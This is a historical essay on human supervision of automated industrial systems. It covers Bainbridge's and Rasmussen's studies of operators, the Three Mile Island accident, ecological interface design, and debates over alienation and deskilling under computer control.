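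Experienced operators and university students did this job on a computer simulation. The two groups' recorded actions differed little, and there were too few to show much about how anyone had reached a decision. The researchers therefore asked them to say what they were thinking as they worked. Bainbridge divided the transcripts into phrases and found that about a dozen mental routines accounted for most of the phrases.

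When power use was within limits, experienced operators reviewed the furnaces, noted which would change stage next and worked out what to do when it did. When it was outside them, they looked first for a coming change that would correct it, and only then for a furnace whose power they could cut. Beginners reacted to errors after they appeared. They also went through the furnaces in alphabetical order, whereas experienced operators grouped those at the same stage.

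The operators alternated between these activities and did not watch the power displays continuously. They could miss a large change until they finished what they were considering. They also sometimes acted on an old prediction after a new event had made the action unnecessary. Interruptions unrelated to the task, such as a question about sugar in their tea, did no harm, and the operators picked up where they had left off.

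These transcripts show things that records of knob settings cannot, but the operators usually announced how large a change they would make without giving a reason. Bainbridge suggested that people stop being aware of decisions they have made many times, so thinking aloud may reveal least about the parts of a job they have practised most.

The engineer Jens Rasmussen used the same method at Risø, a Danish atomic research laboratory. Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026) says that he had helped design the control room of a Danish reactor and had studied how technicians found faults in electronic circuits. In a 1974 paper with Aage Jensen, he reported that the technicians preferred a rapid series of easy checks to a few measurements that required more thought.

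The technicians' preference for following the signal from the start was sensible, because it left them little to remember or work out and each check might take only seconds. It could require more checks, however. If one of eight stages is faulty, following the signal may take seven checks, while testing at the midpoint each time takes three. Rasmussen later described another drawback, that people reasoning in this way seldom go back and try another line of thought.

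### Skills, rules and knowledge

By the early 1980s, designers wanted to predict what operators would do in rare accidents, for which they had almost no data. In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), Rasmussen argued that no single equation could describe everything an operator does. He divided behaviour into three levels, according to what guides it, and matched each level with its own kind of information.

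| Level | What guides the person | How the person treats a reading |
|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | Practised movements that need no conscious attention | As a signal, a continuous measure of position or change |
| Rule-based | A stored rule or procedure | As a sign, a cue for a particular action |
| Knowledge-based | An explicit goal, and a mental model for testing plans | As a symbol, a fact to reason with |

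His example was a flowmeter on a pipe with a valve. Suppose the needle stands at 5 litres a second.

An operator who is slowly closing the valve treats the needle as a signal, and a reading of 5 shows only how far the flow still has to fall. Once the valve is shut, the flow should be zero, and the same reading becomes a sign. The operator follows a rule learned from experience and recalibrates the meter. If the needle still reads 5 after recalibration, no familiar rule applies. The operator has to treat the reading as a symbol and work out where 5 litres a second could be going, and may conclude that the pipe has a leak.

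Operators can use the same reading on the same instrument in different ways, depending on the situation, their expectations and their training, so the form of a display does not determine how they will use it. People learning a task may have to reason about steps that they will later do by rule, and eventually without thinking. Rasmussen also warned that the boundaries between levels are not sharp and that a person works at several levels at once, like a driver who steers by habit while deciding on a route.

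Rules usually serve operators well because they condense past successes and save slow reasoning. But an operator may use a rule successfully for years without knowing why it works, and so without knowing when it will stop working.

### Why one level up, how one level down

An operator at the knowledge-based level needs a way to think about a plant with thousands of parts. Rasmussen studied transcripts of technicians repairing computers and operators running plants, and concluded that people move between descriptions of the same system at different levels of abstraction. He listed five levels, which became known as the abstraction hierarchy. Here they describe the cooling of a nuclear reactor.

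| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Produce electricity without damaging the core |
| Abstract function | Balance the water and heat entering the system against what leaves |
| Generalised function | Supply water, remove heat, control pressure |
| Physical function | What each pump, valve and heater does |
| Physical form | Where the equipment is, and its shape and condition |

An operator moves up a level by asking "why?" and down a level by asking "how?" For example, a pump forcing water into the reactor is running to supply water, and the water is needed to replace what the system is losing. Asking how the plant can supply water leads back down, possibly to several other pumps. If the first pump fails, the operator can go up to the function and down again to a different machine.

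Physical causes explain faults from the bottom up. A worn seal lets a valve leak, the leak upsets the water balance, and the core may overheat. But the leak is a fault only because the valve's purpose is to hold water in, and purposes are defined from the top down. Rasmussen found that people diagnosing faults needed to reason in both directions, from the top down to establish what should be happening and from the bottom up to explain what was happening.

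### Three Mile Island

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania gave Rasmussen an example. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, reconstructed the accident minute by minute.

The water that cooled the core of the plant's second reactor was held at about 2,155 pounds per square inch, which kept it from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, normally holding water with steam above it, kept the pressure steady. Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps stopped feeding water to a separate circuit that took heat from the reactor's cooling water. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve on the pressurizer opened, and eight seconds after the first pump failed, the reactor shut itself down. The radioactive material in the core still produced about 6 per cent as much heat as before.

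The valve should have closed about five seconds later. A light in the control room indicated that the electricity holding it open had gone off, and the operators took this to mean the valve had shut. But it had stuck open, and stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes.

Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and forced in about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. Falling pressure was one sign of a leak. But the level in the pressurizer was rising, and the operators had learned never to let the system "go solid", or fill completely with water, because they would then have trouble controlling the pressure. About two and a half minutes later, an operator shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

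At first the water level in the pressurizer rose because more water was entering the system than leaving it, and because the water expanded as it heated. About five and a half minutes into the accident, with the pumps already cut back, the water in the reactor began to boil. The steam took up room and pushed more water into the pressurizer, which looked fuller while the system as a whole was emptying. In the first 100 minutes about 32,000 gallons, an average of 320 gallons a minute, escaped through the valve and a drain line that the crew was using to lower the level. The emergency pumps could have replaced three times as much at full flow, but at the reduced flow they replaced less than a third of it. The top of the core came out of the water, and much of the fuel was badly damaged.

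In Rasmussen's terms, the crew treated the pressurizer level as a sign. A high level meant they should add less water, which was right in every situation they had trained for. They needed to read level, pressure and temperature together as symbols. Water at 580°F is liquid at the reactor's normal pressure but boils when the pressure falls to roughly 1,300 pounds per square inch. The control room displayed pressure and temperature, but no instrument showed directly that the water was turning to steam.

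One of the operators, Edward Frederick, told Congress that in accidents the designers had not expected, the indications could "lead you to make wrong inferences". Another, Craig Faust, said the crew had been trying to work out which procedure applied, and that nobody had written one for what was happening. Rasmussen quotes both to illustrate how hard it is to stop looking for a rule when none exists.

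The abstraction hierarchy makes it clearer what information the crew lacked. The light showed an electrical command, which belongs to the level of equipment. To learn whether the core was safe, the crew had to know whether more water was leaving than entering, and no display showed that balance. The readings that hinted at it were scattered and had other explanations. One procedure listed a temperature of 200°F in the pipe below the relief valve as evidence that the valve was open. The operators knew that the pipe normally ran at about 198°F because a valve leaked slightly, so they dismissed a higher reading as leftover heat. The recorded temperature reached 285°F.

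More than 100 alarms went off in the early minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the trivial ones. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," Faust said. The printer that listed the alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind.

Other investigators blamed operator error. The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the pumps on, but thought this did not explain why trained people had turned them down. It criticised their training, confusing procedures, the control room and the industry's failure to learn from earlier incidents. In 1977, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, a relief valve stuck open, the water level rose while the pressure fell, and operators interfered with the emergency pumps. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer wrote a strongly worded warning 13 months before Three Mile Island, but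 no new instructions reached the operators.

Rasmussen's framework fits this account well, but it explains the accident only after the fact and makes deeper knowledge seem a more reliable remedy than it was. The plant's technical support superintendent arrived 45 minutes into the accident and was as puzzled as the crew by the combination of high level and low pressure. The engineers who understood that combination had worked it out at their desks, from records of other events. Understanding helps, but operators also need time to use it and displays that show the relevant facts together.

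Nearly all the radioactive iodine stayed inside the plant, and the Commission expected negligible physical effects on public health. Afterwards the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to install a display summarising the state of the main safety functions. The industry also rewrote its emergency procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms, such as a core losing its cooling, before identifying the cause.

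### What a mental model is supposed to be

People often explain the Three Mile Island accident by saying that the operators had the wrong mental model. A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system works. The idea goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that people carry a small-scale model of the world in their heads and try out actions on it. In control theory, the phrase could mean something exact, such as a set of equations that an operator uses to predict what the plant will do.

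Bainbridge thought that equations left out much of what operators know, including their routines for doing the job, which she treated as part of their understanding. She separated this lasting knowledge from the "mental picture", which holds the present state of the process, such as which furnace will change next. At Three Mile Island, the crew's lasting knowledge had a gap, because they did not understand how the pressurizer behaved when water boiled elsewhere. Their mental picture was also wrong, because they believed that the valve was shut. Teaching the physics would repair the gap, but correcting the picture required a light that showed the valve's real position.

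In 1986 William Rouse and Nancy Morris tried to bring together the many uses of the term "mental model". They defined mental models as what allows people to describe a system's purpose and form, explain its workings and present state, and predict its future. This definition is broad enough to cover most of what anyone knows about a machine. The term was also causing confusion outside process control. An early chapter of *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a US National Research Council report on what software users know, is headed "Models of What, Held by Whom?"

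The definition of a mental model has kept widening. ShadowBox Training's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix* describes how the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues interviewed and observed eight petrochemical panel operators. The researchers first defined a mental model as someone's understanding of how a thing works, then widened the definition to include the operators' knowledge of how the system fails and how to work around its faults. The wider definition is closer to what operators use, but it makes a mental model harder to distinguish from experience.

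### Can anyone measure one?

To find out what mental model an operator has, researchers asked people to think aloud, explain the plant, predict what it would do after a change, or diagnose faults. Some fitted equations to the operator's actions and treated the best-fitting equation as the model.

Each method has trouble separating the operator's mental model from the operator's performance. Bainbridge cites A. M. Andrew's finding that, at least in simple control tasks, working with an explicit model of the process can be mathematically equivalent to working without one. At the water bath, for example, one person might calculate that 30 degrees of warming needs six minutes of full heat, while another has learned to turn the heat off after six minutes whenever the gap is 30 degrees. Their actions would be identical, so no analysis of the heater settings could show which of them understands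 the bath.

An experimenter can tell them apart by changing something. If the bath holds twice as much water, the first person can work out that it will need about twelve minutes, while the second will turn the heat off too soon. A new situation therefore gives better evidence than many routine ones. But the test shows only that the first person knows how heating time depends on volume, not how the mind represents that knowledge. The person may also have worked the answer out for the first time when the experimenter asked.

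Asking people directly is risky for a different reason. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often cannot report what influenced them. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. Nobody gave position as the reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that reports are much more trustworthy when people say what they are thinking during a task than when they explain themselves later. Their argument supports the method Bainbridge and Rasmussen used, but only for thoughts that people are aware of having.

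Rouse and Morris concluded that there are probably limits to how much anyone can learn about the "black box" of the human mind. These limits matter least for practical work that doesn't need a complete picture of an operator's mental model. For example, a trainer who finds that an operator believes a high pressurizer level always means a full system has learned something important, however the operator's mind represents that belief.

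### Sorting errors

The framework connects behaviour to its source, so it also offered a way to classify mistakes. The British psychologist James Reason built on it for the error model in his book *Human Error* (1990). A teaching slide by Johnson, at the University of Glasgow, lists the typical errors at each level. Skill-based errors come from the natural variability of human performance. Rule-based errors come from misjudging the situation, applying the wrong rule or misremembering the right one. Knowledge-based errors come from incomplete or incorrect knowledge, and from workload.

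In the flowmeter example, an operator who reaches for one valve but turns the one next to it makes a skill-based error. An operator who keeps recalibrating the meter while the pipe leaks misapplies a rule. An operator who does not know about a bypass pipe and concludes that the water must be escaping at a pump reasons from faulty knowledge.

The different kinds of error need different remedies. Better spacing of the valves may prevent the first error but would not prevent the others. Telling the operator to be more careful is unlikely to help with any of them. Reason combined data from three earlier studies, in which about 60 per cent of errors were skill-based and about 10 per cent were knowledge-based. People do far more things by habit than by reasoning, so these figures do not show that reasoning is safer.

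The analyst often has to guess which level the person was working at. Cutting the water at Three Mile Island looks like a rule-based error, in which a good rule was applied in the wrong situation. But an operator who reasoned that the valve was shut and the level was rising, so the system must be filling, would have taken the same action through a knowledge-based error. Testimony can help to distinguish the two, though it is given after the event by people with reason to defend themselves.

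### Bainbridge's objection

Bainbridge became one of the framework's most persistent critics. She thought it described technicians better than operators. Unlike a faulty instrument on a technician's bench, a plant keeps changing while its operators think. They keep their overview of the plant up to date, look for information they expect to need, and plan for future events. She argued that Rasmussen's model had no mechanism for any of this.

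Bainbridge's own transcripts support the objection. Experienced furnace operators constantly made predictions in work they knew well, whereas Rasmussen linked reasoning with a mental model mainly to unfamiliar situations. An overview also matters for automation, because a person who takes over from a computer has not had time to build one. Bainbridge returns to this point in *Ironies of Automation* (1983).

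Rasmussen's own paper answers the charge that the levels exclude prediction. He wrote that the levels interact in ways his diagram showed only roughly, and that functional reasoning can run alongside rule-following. He also said that he wanted a framework to help designers match displays to types of situation, not a complete theory of the mind. But if any task can mix all three levels, the framework cannot be used to predict which one an operator will use, and it becomes harder to prove wrong. Bainbridge's criticism seems right about the framework as a theory of thinking. Its value as a guide to design is a separate question, which people could test by building displays.

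### Displays that show the balance

Rasmussen and the engineer Kim Vicente developed a method called ecological interface design. In *On Applying the Skills, Rules, Knowledge Framework to Interface Design*, they write that it aims to support all three levels of behaviour without forcing people to work at a higher level than the task requires. Operators should be able to act directly on the display, find cues that reliably match the state of the process, and see the plant's workings at every level of the abstraction hierarchy when they have to reason.

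The method starts from what limits the plant, such as the conservation of water and heat, because no list of procedures will cover every event. In a later Risø report, Rasmussen, Pejtersen and Schmidt argue more generally that when work changes quickly, designers cannot base a system on existing procedures and should give people the information they need to improvise.

Vicente tested the idea on a small simulated plant with two water tanks, each with its own required temperature and outflow. One display showed the equipment and its settings. The other added the flows of water and heat, with one bar for the water entering a tank, another for the water leaving, and a line joining their ends. A vertical line meant the flows were equal, and a slope meant the tank was filling or emptying. An operator could detect a leak when the water level did not change as the slope indicated. At Three Mile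 Island, a display of this kind for the whole reactor would have had to show water leaving faster than it entered.

Klaus Christoffersen, Christopher Hunter and Vicente had six people run the simulation almost daily for six months, three with the ecological display and three with a simpler one, and reported the results in 1996 and 1997. The two groups became about equally quick at routine work, but people with the simpler display occasionally took much longer than usual. Those with the ecological display were also better at detecting and diagnosing faults. With so few participants, individual differences could account for much of the gap between the groups.

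Tests with professionals support the same conclusion. In 2008, Catherine Burns and colleagues reported that ecological displays improved the situation awareness of licensed nuclear operators using a full plant simulator in Norway, mainly in events that the plant's procedures did not cover. The framework predicts this pattern, since operators who have a suitable rule do not need to see why it works.

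But the displays depend on good instruments. A picture of the water balance needs a measurement of each flow, and one false reading distorts the whole picture. Dal Vernon Reising and Penelope Sanderson found in 2004 that an ecological display with too few sensors could make instrument failures harder to diagnose. The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island misled the crew, and a computer that used it to calculate the balance would have got the balance wrong too. If the designer also measured the flow in the pipe below the valve, the display could show the contradiction.

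## Alienation and the social effects of computer control, 1980 to 1991

Most research on supervisory control measured how well operators performed. In October 1980, Sheridan wrote about how the work affected them in "Computer Control and Human Alienation", an article in MIT's magazine *Technology Review*.

Karl Marx had used the word "alienation" for the condition of workers who have no say over what they make or how they make it. In 1959 the sociologist Melvin Seeman divided the idea into several feelings, including powerlessness, meaninglessness, isolation and "self-estrangement", or doing work that gives no satisfaction in itself. Sheridan used the word for workers' loss of contact, skill, understanding, control and responsibility under computer control.

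Sheridan wrote in a 2014 summary of the article that people often did not understand how an automatic system worked or why it acted as it did, and did not quite trust it. Yet they sometimes expected it to know more than it did, which got them into trouble when something unusual happened. Minch and Ray (1986), in *Alienation and Computer User Attitudes*, list other complaints from the article: computers made operators remote from their jobs, made people dependent and seemed magical, and society no longer believed that hard work led to success, since machines could do the work.

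Sheridan later drew up two lists of the harms. His essay on the history of man-machine research lists six. It dates from 1988 or later, since it mentions the shooting down of a civilian aircraft over the Persian Gulf. His short statement *Automation* lists twelve, adding unemployment, isolation from other people, erratic workload and the centralisation of management control.

### How supervision produces each harm

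Both lists are brief, and neither estimates how common the harms are. In *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work* (1981), Zuboff, a social psychologist who had done field work in several large organisations, described workplaces where several of the harms had already appeared. Her paper shows how the harms can arise but not how often, because it does not count how many people felt each one.

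A supervisor sees and changes the work only through a computer, and can feel cut off from the product. One of Zuboff's subjects, a former operator of a linotype machine, which cast lines of type in metal, now typed at a terminal and said, "I don't know where those letters go or what happens to them." At a bank branch where the terminals updated accounts at once, the staff kept writing paper tickets against the wishes of top management. They first said they needed a backup, but their manager later explained that people needed something they could put their hands on. This separation from the product probably also causes Sheridan's "sense of not being productive", since it is hard to take credit for something one never sees.

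**Deskilling.** When programmers turn a worker's judgment into rules, the worker has less to judge. Bill collectors at a chain of discount stores had prided themselves on knowing their customers and how to coax them into paying. A new system chose each account for them and put the file on the screen. Its designers told Zuboff that they had tried to put the brains of Bill Smith, who had managed collections for thirty years, into the computer. One collector felt that anyone could now do the job. These workers lost pride and standing along with their skill. In 1983 Bainbridge took up the separate question of whether the loss of skill also leaves operators unable to take over in an emergency.

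Computer control can isolate workers, because one operator supervising machines can do the work of several people, and the computer can answer questions that colleagues used to answer. In a bank's commercial credit office, employees who used to ask a supervisor or co-worker for information looked it up on the terminal instead, and complained of being cut off.

**Mystification and misplaced trust.** The supervisor sees the computer's results but usually not the rules that produced them. A data analyst at another bank trusted the system so little that she repeated many of its calculations by hand, which nearly doubled the time a report took. People who cannot check a result can do little except accept it or redo the work, so not knowing the rules can lead to too much trust or too little.

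When a computer recommends an action and a person approves it, either may be the source of a mistake, and people can stop taking responsibility for the work. An office worker told Zuboff that correcting an error in the computer took so much red tape that people tended to let it go, and hoped that bad information would get them their old jobs back. Some bill collectors recorded work they had not done, so their managers saw high productivity figures that the monthly revenue did not match.

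**A sense of enslavement.** New accounts kept appearing on the collectors' screens however many they finished, and managers could check their output second by second. This reversed supervisory control, because the computer set the pace and reported on the worker. The collectors' misery is good evidence of what computers can do to office work, but weaker evidence of what they can do to the work of pilots or plant operators.

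Zuboff's only example of a supervisor in the strict sense was an airline pilot who was bored and angry at having to "babysit a control panel". He may not have been typical, since most of the Boeing 767 pilots in Curry's survey liked their aircraft.

Minch and Ray tested whether these complaints belong together. They gave 257 university students a questionnaire built on Seeman's kinds of alienation, expecting the answers to form six groups, but they formed only two. One concerned using a computer oneself, with statements such as "I don't understand computer output", and the other concerned what computers do to people in general, such as robbing them of jobs. Someone can evidently be at ease using a computer and still fear what computers do to people. But the students were taking computer-related classes and most had already used computers, so the result may not apply to workers who had no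 choice about using them.

### Four dilemmas

In the essay from the late 1980s, Sheridan argued that telerobots sharpened four old dilemmas. He named them as pairs.

*Determinism versus free will.* Engineers had usually taken an operator's goal as given and measured how close the operator came to it. As computers take over the detailed work, the supervisor's main job is to choose the goal, and no fixed standard remains for judging the result. For example, a pipeline operator may have to decide whether to shut down for a possible leak. An engineer cannot score that decision without knowing how much spilled oil the operator would accept to avoid an hour's lost production. A computer that gives advice also needs some measure of such values, but people find them hard to state. Sheridan suggested that deciding what is good might be the last role left to people, and he knew nobody who thought a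 computer could do it.

The public expects professionals to make no mistakes, but it also wants them to solve new problems, which takes some trial and error. Sheridan reported that many people who had analysed industrial accidents thought operators would have discovered what was going wrong if they had had more freedom to make small errors. Others wanted to treat people like machine parts, estimate how often they fail and eliminate the failures. Three Mile Island gives some support to each side. The crew followed a rule about the water level too rigidly, but they also damaged the core by overriding pumps that had started automatically.

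Telerobots keep people out of dangerous places and extend their reach, but they do so by putting distance between people and their work. An operator on a ship is safer than a diver but no longer touches the seabed. Sheridan thought companies might avoid some of the resulting alienation by employing more skilled and better-educated people, but doubted that this would always be economically, legally or ethically feasible. He thought education and participation served operators best, and that operators should help decide whether to bring such machines into the workplace and continue to have a say in how they are used.

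Some researchers modelled the operator objectively, as one more component, while others advocated for the worker. Sheridan had seen this disagreement firsthand in the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), the worldwide body for control engineering. He thought both approaches were necessary and very hard to combine. He wanted "productivity" to mean both more output for the same resources and workers' sense of having done something worthwhile.

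### The engineers' debate

In 1971 IFAC set up a committee on the social effects of automation, partly to make all control engineers aware of the social consequences of their work. Sheridan, Tibor Vámos and Shuhei Aida presented "Adapting Automation to Man, Culture and Society" at IFAC's 1981 world congress in Kyoto, and the journal *Automatica* published it in 1983. They asked how far automation should go, and answered with a scale of the "degrees of assistance" that a computer might give a supervisor. Each step on the scale changes how much of a decision the worker still makes, so the scale served a social purpose as well as a technical one. Mårtensson and Černetič (2002) count the paper as one of two historic milestones in the field in their *IFAC 2002 Milestone Report*.

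The other is Martin, Kivinen and colleagues (1991), *Appropriate Automation Integrating Technical, Human, Organizational, Economic and Cultural Factors*, which began as a lecture at the 1990 congress in Tallinn. They report a Delphi study, a structured way of collecting expert opinion, that Sheridan ran at the 1984 congress in Budapest. He questioned twenty experts from IFAC's social-effects committee and its man-machine group about how to create good working conditions in industry. Jan Forslin interpreted the answers three years later:

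| Subject | Man-machine group | Social-effects group |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between people | A nuisance | An asset |
| The person | An appendix to the machine | A user of tools |
| How change should happen | Implementation | Participation |
| Social objective | Control | Emancipation |

Such neat contrasts, drawn from twenty people, probably exaggerate the differences between the groups. Sheridan, for example, belonged to the man-machine tradition but had also written about alienation. Martin and colleagues thought more people were learning to combine the two views as the field matured.

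Their own argument was that a person can carry responsibility only with the knowledge and skill to master the situation and the authority and freedom to act. This explains Sheridan's "abandoned responsibility" better than weakness of character does. Operators who lack the authority to veto the computer or the knowledge to follow its reasoning cannot carry responsibility, even if others call them responsible.

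Martin and colleagues applied the same test to engineers. They argued that engineers should build social requirements into their designs, and sometimes refuse to work on a project whose harmful effects are plain, even though a designer who can improve a display usually cannot stop the company from selling the system where it will do harm. One project to design an automated assembly cell had shown a way to build in social requirements. Its designers planned the division of tasks, the jobs and the organisation alongside the hardware and software.

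They also held that people should make the final decision when lives are at stake. Their example was the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iran Air Airbus over the Gulf in 1988, killing 290 people. They argued that the ship had so many instruments that its officers could not cope with the complexity under stress. The case supports their point about complexity but not the one about final decisions, because a person did give the order to fire, and requiring human approval does not protect people if the person approving cannot make sense of the screen.

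Their recommendations seem to have spread slowly. In 2002 Mårtensson and Černetič wrote that control engineers still had to be persuaded of the long-term benefits of such methods.

### Machines or managers

Sheridan mostly described alienation as a problem between an operator and a machine. Others held employers more responsible. Harry Braverman, in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), argued that managers had long been separating the planning of work from its execution, because simple jobs are cheaper to fill and easier to control. One of his examples was automatic machine tools. A skilled machinist could both program and run such a tool, but companies commonly gave the programming to an office and left the machinist to mind the machine.

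Mike Cooley, an Irish engineer and trade unionist who worked in Britain, made a similar case from inside the aerospace industry. In the mid-1970s, Cooley and other workers at Lucas Aerospace, whose jobs were at risk, drew up a plan for socially useful products that the company could make instead of weapons. The plan included remote-controlled arms, which Cooley liked because they kept the operator's skill at the centre of the work, whereas a robot would replace it. His preference was nearly the opposite of Sheridan's. Direct control suits a dangerous job close by, but it is impractical for a machine on the Moon, because the operator on Earth must wait after every movement to see the result.

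Ketelboeter (1981), in *Where Is Automation in Manufacturing Headed?*, looked at who benefits when a factory automates. Linked machining stations could do the same work with as little as a fifth of the workforce. Responsibility for the machines moved from the people beside them to programmers elsewhere. Managers gained tighter control, and engineers got to build more new technology, which their careers depend on. Ketelboeter cited studies by Donald Gerwin, who found that an enthusiastic engineer usually persuaded management to buy such systems and that cost justification came second, even at $20 million each. Ketelboeter also thought companies were discarding knowledge they needed, because machinists notice a thick casting or an odd vibration and adjust to it in ways that no process plan contains.

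The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, studied automation at seven small metalworking shops and three large manufacturers. OTA's *The Effects of Programmable Automation on the Work Environment* (1984) concludes that the technology does not make any one way of organising work unavoidable. Maintenance jobs had become more challenging and spot welding less tiring, but running a computer-controlled machine tool was less challenging than running an ordinary one. Some jobs were stressful because the equipment was complex and expensive and workers had little say over the pace of their work. OTA found only limited evidence that better jobs would also raise efficiency, so employers had no clear financial reason to choose them.

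Zuboff gives an example of workers changing the arrangement at Volvo's plant in Kalmar, Sweden, where a computer flashed a red light when it detected a quality problem. The workers accepted that someone would check their work, but insisted that a foreman take over the task because they could argue with a foreman and explain themselves.

Braverman's explanation fits the collectors' quotas and the machinists' loss of programming work, which managers could have arranged differently. It fits operators' separation from their work less well, because an operator who runs an undersea arm from a ship would see the job through a camera under any employer. By proposing that workers have a say in how the machines are used, Sheridan implicitly accepted part of Braverman's case, because a say is worth having only if the machines leave a choice. Helping to design a system may give workers better jobs, but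 it does not help those whose jobs the system eliminates, a limit that Sheridan did not discuss.

### Does full automation restore what the assembly line took away?

The sociologist Robert Blauner had argued more hopefully in *Alienation and Freedom* (1964) that alienation was low among craft workers, rose with machine tending and the assembly line, and fell again in automated plants such as chemical works, where each operator looks after a larger share of the process. If he was right, the supervisors Sheridan described should be less alienated than the factory workers before them.

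In the doctoral thesis *Man-Machine Relationships, Attitudes Toward Work and Meanings in the Work Role*, Shepard (1968) tested the idea on 305 workers: craft workers and assemblers in the car industry, and monitors in an oil refinery. The table gives the percentage of each group who scored high on each measure.

| Measure | Craft workers | Assemblers | Monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerlessness: little freedom or control in the work | 19 | 93 | 43 |
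| Meaninglessness: not knowing how the job relates to others | 42 | 73 | 34 |
| Normlessness: promotion does not depend on merit | 52 | 63 | 36 |
| Isolation from the organisation's goals and values | 48 | 78 | 24 |
| Work is only a means to other things | 48 | 69 | 29 |

The monitors did better than the assemblers on every measure, and better than the craft workers on every measure except powerlessness, where the monitors' figure was more than twice as high. That exception matters because loss of control is central to Sheridan's complaint.

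Other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Nine in ten assemblers were 35 or younger, and a similar share had family incomes below $8,000, whereas most monitors and craft workers were older and better off. When Shepard compared only older workers, or only those with higher incomes, the differences in powerlessness and isolation remained, but most other differences became too small to rule out chance. The monitors also worked in a different industry, so the study cannot separate the effect of automation from that of working for an oil company.

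*Alienation And Factory Workers*, a review of Blauner's book in the magazine *Dissent*, raised a more basic problem with measuring alienation by questionnaire. Blauner had found little self-estrangement among textile workers who tended machines, because their traditional communities had never led them to expect control or self-expression at work. A questionnaire can therefore give a low alienation score to people in poor jobs who have learned to want nothing better.

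Sociologists returned to the question in the 1980s. Hull, Friedman and Rogers (1982), in *The Effect of Technology on Alienation from Work*, studied blue-collar workers, and their results favoured Blauner over the followers of Marx. Vallas and Yarrow (1987), in *Advanced Technology and Worker Alienation*, replied that Hull and colleagues had measured job satisfaction, which is not what Marx meant by alienation, and had ignored relations between workers and managers. Both criticisms seem fair, but they weaken the finding and do not show that the opposite is true.

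Particular industries do not follow Blauner's curve neatly. Printers were a standard example of skilled craft workers, but Wallace and Kalleberg (1982), in *Industrial Transformation and the Decline of Craft*, traced the decline of their skill between 1931 and 1978 and connected it with falling profit margins, which led large firms to introduce computerised typesetting. Vallas (1988), in *New Technology, Job Content, and Worker Alienation*, found that jobs in the US communications industry became more skilled between 1950 and 1980. After that the trend reversed, and the more automated a workplace was, the less freedom and thought its jobs involved. Automation may therefore raise skill for a time and lower it later, the reverse of the order Blauner proposed.

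Haddad and Senter (2017), in *The Relationship of Technology to Workers' Alienation*, analyzed a 1972–73 survey of 1,455 employed Americans. They found some support for Blauner, but the type of technology had only a moderate effect on alienation, weaker than the effects of workers' personal characteristics and circumstances.

### Automation as an alien

Sheridan returned to the subject in 2014 in *Automation as alien*, an article for air traffic controllers and pilots. In 1980 he had written about workers estranged from their work, but now he described the machine as the alien, "an alien being like automation" that operators had to learn to live with. He compared the computer to the Golem, a creature of Jewish tradition that does what its maker instructs, which is not necessarily what people want.

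He advised operators to learn the logic by which the automation switches itself on and off, and to complain if the logic is too hard to follow or the training inadequate. He also said they should know what the system cannot do, how to take back control and how long that takes. He was particularly worried about the time. If automation alerted a controller only when two aircraft might collide, the controller would have to drop another task, understand the situation, decide what to do and reach the pilots in time to prevent a collision.

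Sheridan also returned to the subject of responsibility. Blame is fairly clear when equipment breaks, but more often, he wrote, unusual weather combines with software that was not designed for it and people who slightly misunderstand what the system is doing. He wanted developers to set clear rules about who has authority and who is responsible. He did not discuss jobs, isolation or managers' control in the article, so its criticism is narrower than that in his lists.

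More recent evidence comes from office workers, who now supervise software that writes and analyses for them. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used such tools at work. Respondents said they put less effort into producing material and more into checking it, fitting it into their own work and overseeing the result. Those with more confidence in the tool reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. The survey relied on self-reports, and it cannot show whether confidence reduced people's effort or whether they trusted the tool with tasks that needed little thought.

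## Bainbridge's ironies and the research agenda of 1983

Workers resent losing their skills, and the loss endangers other people when those workers have to take over from a failed computer. A workshop and a paper dealt with this danger in 1983. In February the US National Research Council brought nine specialists to Sarasota, Florida, for a two-day workshop on supervisory control. Sheridan chaired it, and Curry, Moray, Rasmussen and Stassen took part. The participants described the supervisor's job and how little anyone knew about doing it well. Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, a five-page paper based on a conference talk from September 1982. She argued that the job, as engineers usually designed it, was close to impossible.

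### One operator and two kinds of computer

In the workshop's report, Sheridan and Hennessy place two kinds of computer between the operator and the plant. A human-interactive computer in the control room accepts commands, displays the state of the process and may offer advice. Task-interactive computers nearer the machinery each run one control loop, such as keeping a tank at the right level. One human-interactive computer can send commands to many task-interactive ones, so a single operator can direct many loops.

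Under the strict definition of supervisory control, the computer closes the control loop itself. The broad definition also covers a computer that combines raw readings into a summary display, or that turns a short command into detailed actions without checking their results. The operator works through the same screen in both cases and may not know which kind of computer is in use. If the operator orders a valve to close and it sticks, a computer that senses the valve's position can report the failure, but one that only sends the command will show that the command was sent. The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island likewise showed the crew the command, not the valve's position.

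A power station can illustrate the fast, medium and slow loops among the supervisor's five functions. A task-interactive computer might keep a boiler's water level at 50 per cent of its range by moving a feedwater valve that is normally 60 per cent open.

- In the fast loop, the operator monitors and adjusts. The operator glances at the level and the valve every few minutes. When demand for electricity falls in the evening, the operator turns the power setting down from 100 to 90 per cent, and the computer closes the valve a little.
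- In the medium loop, the operator intervenes and then gives new instructions. If a pump feeding the boiler stops, the operator takes the valve out of automatic control, starts a spare pump, waits for the level to settle, and hands the valve back to the computer with a new setting.
- In the slow loop, the operator learns and plans. The crew finds that a clogged filter stopped the pump, and arranges to change the filter every month instead of every three.

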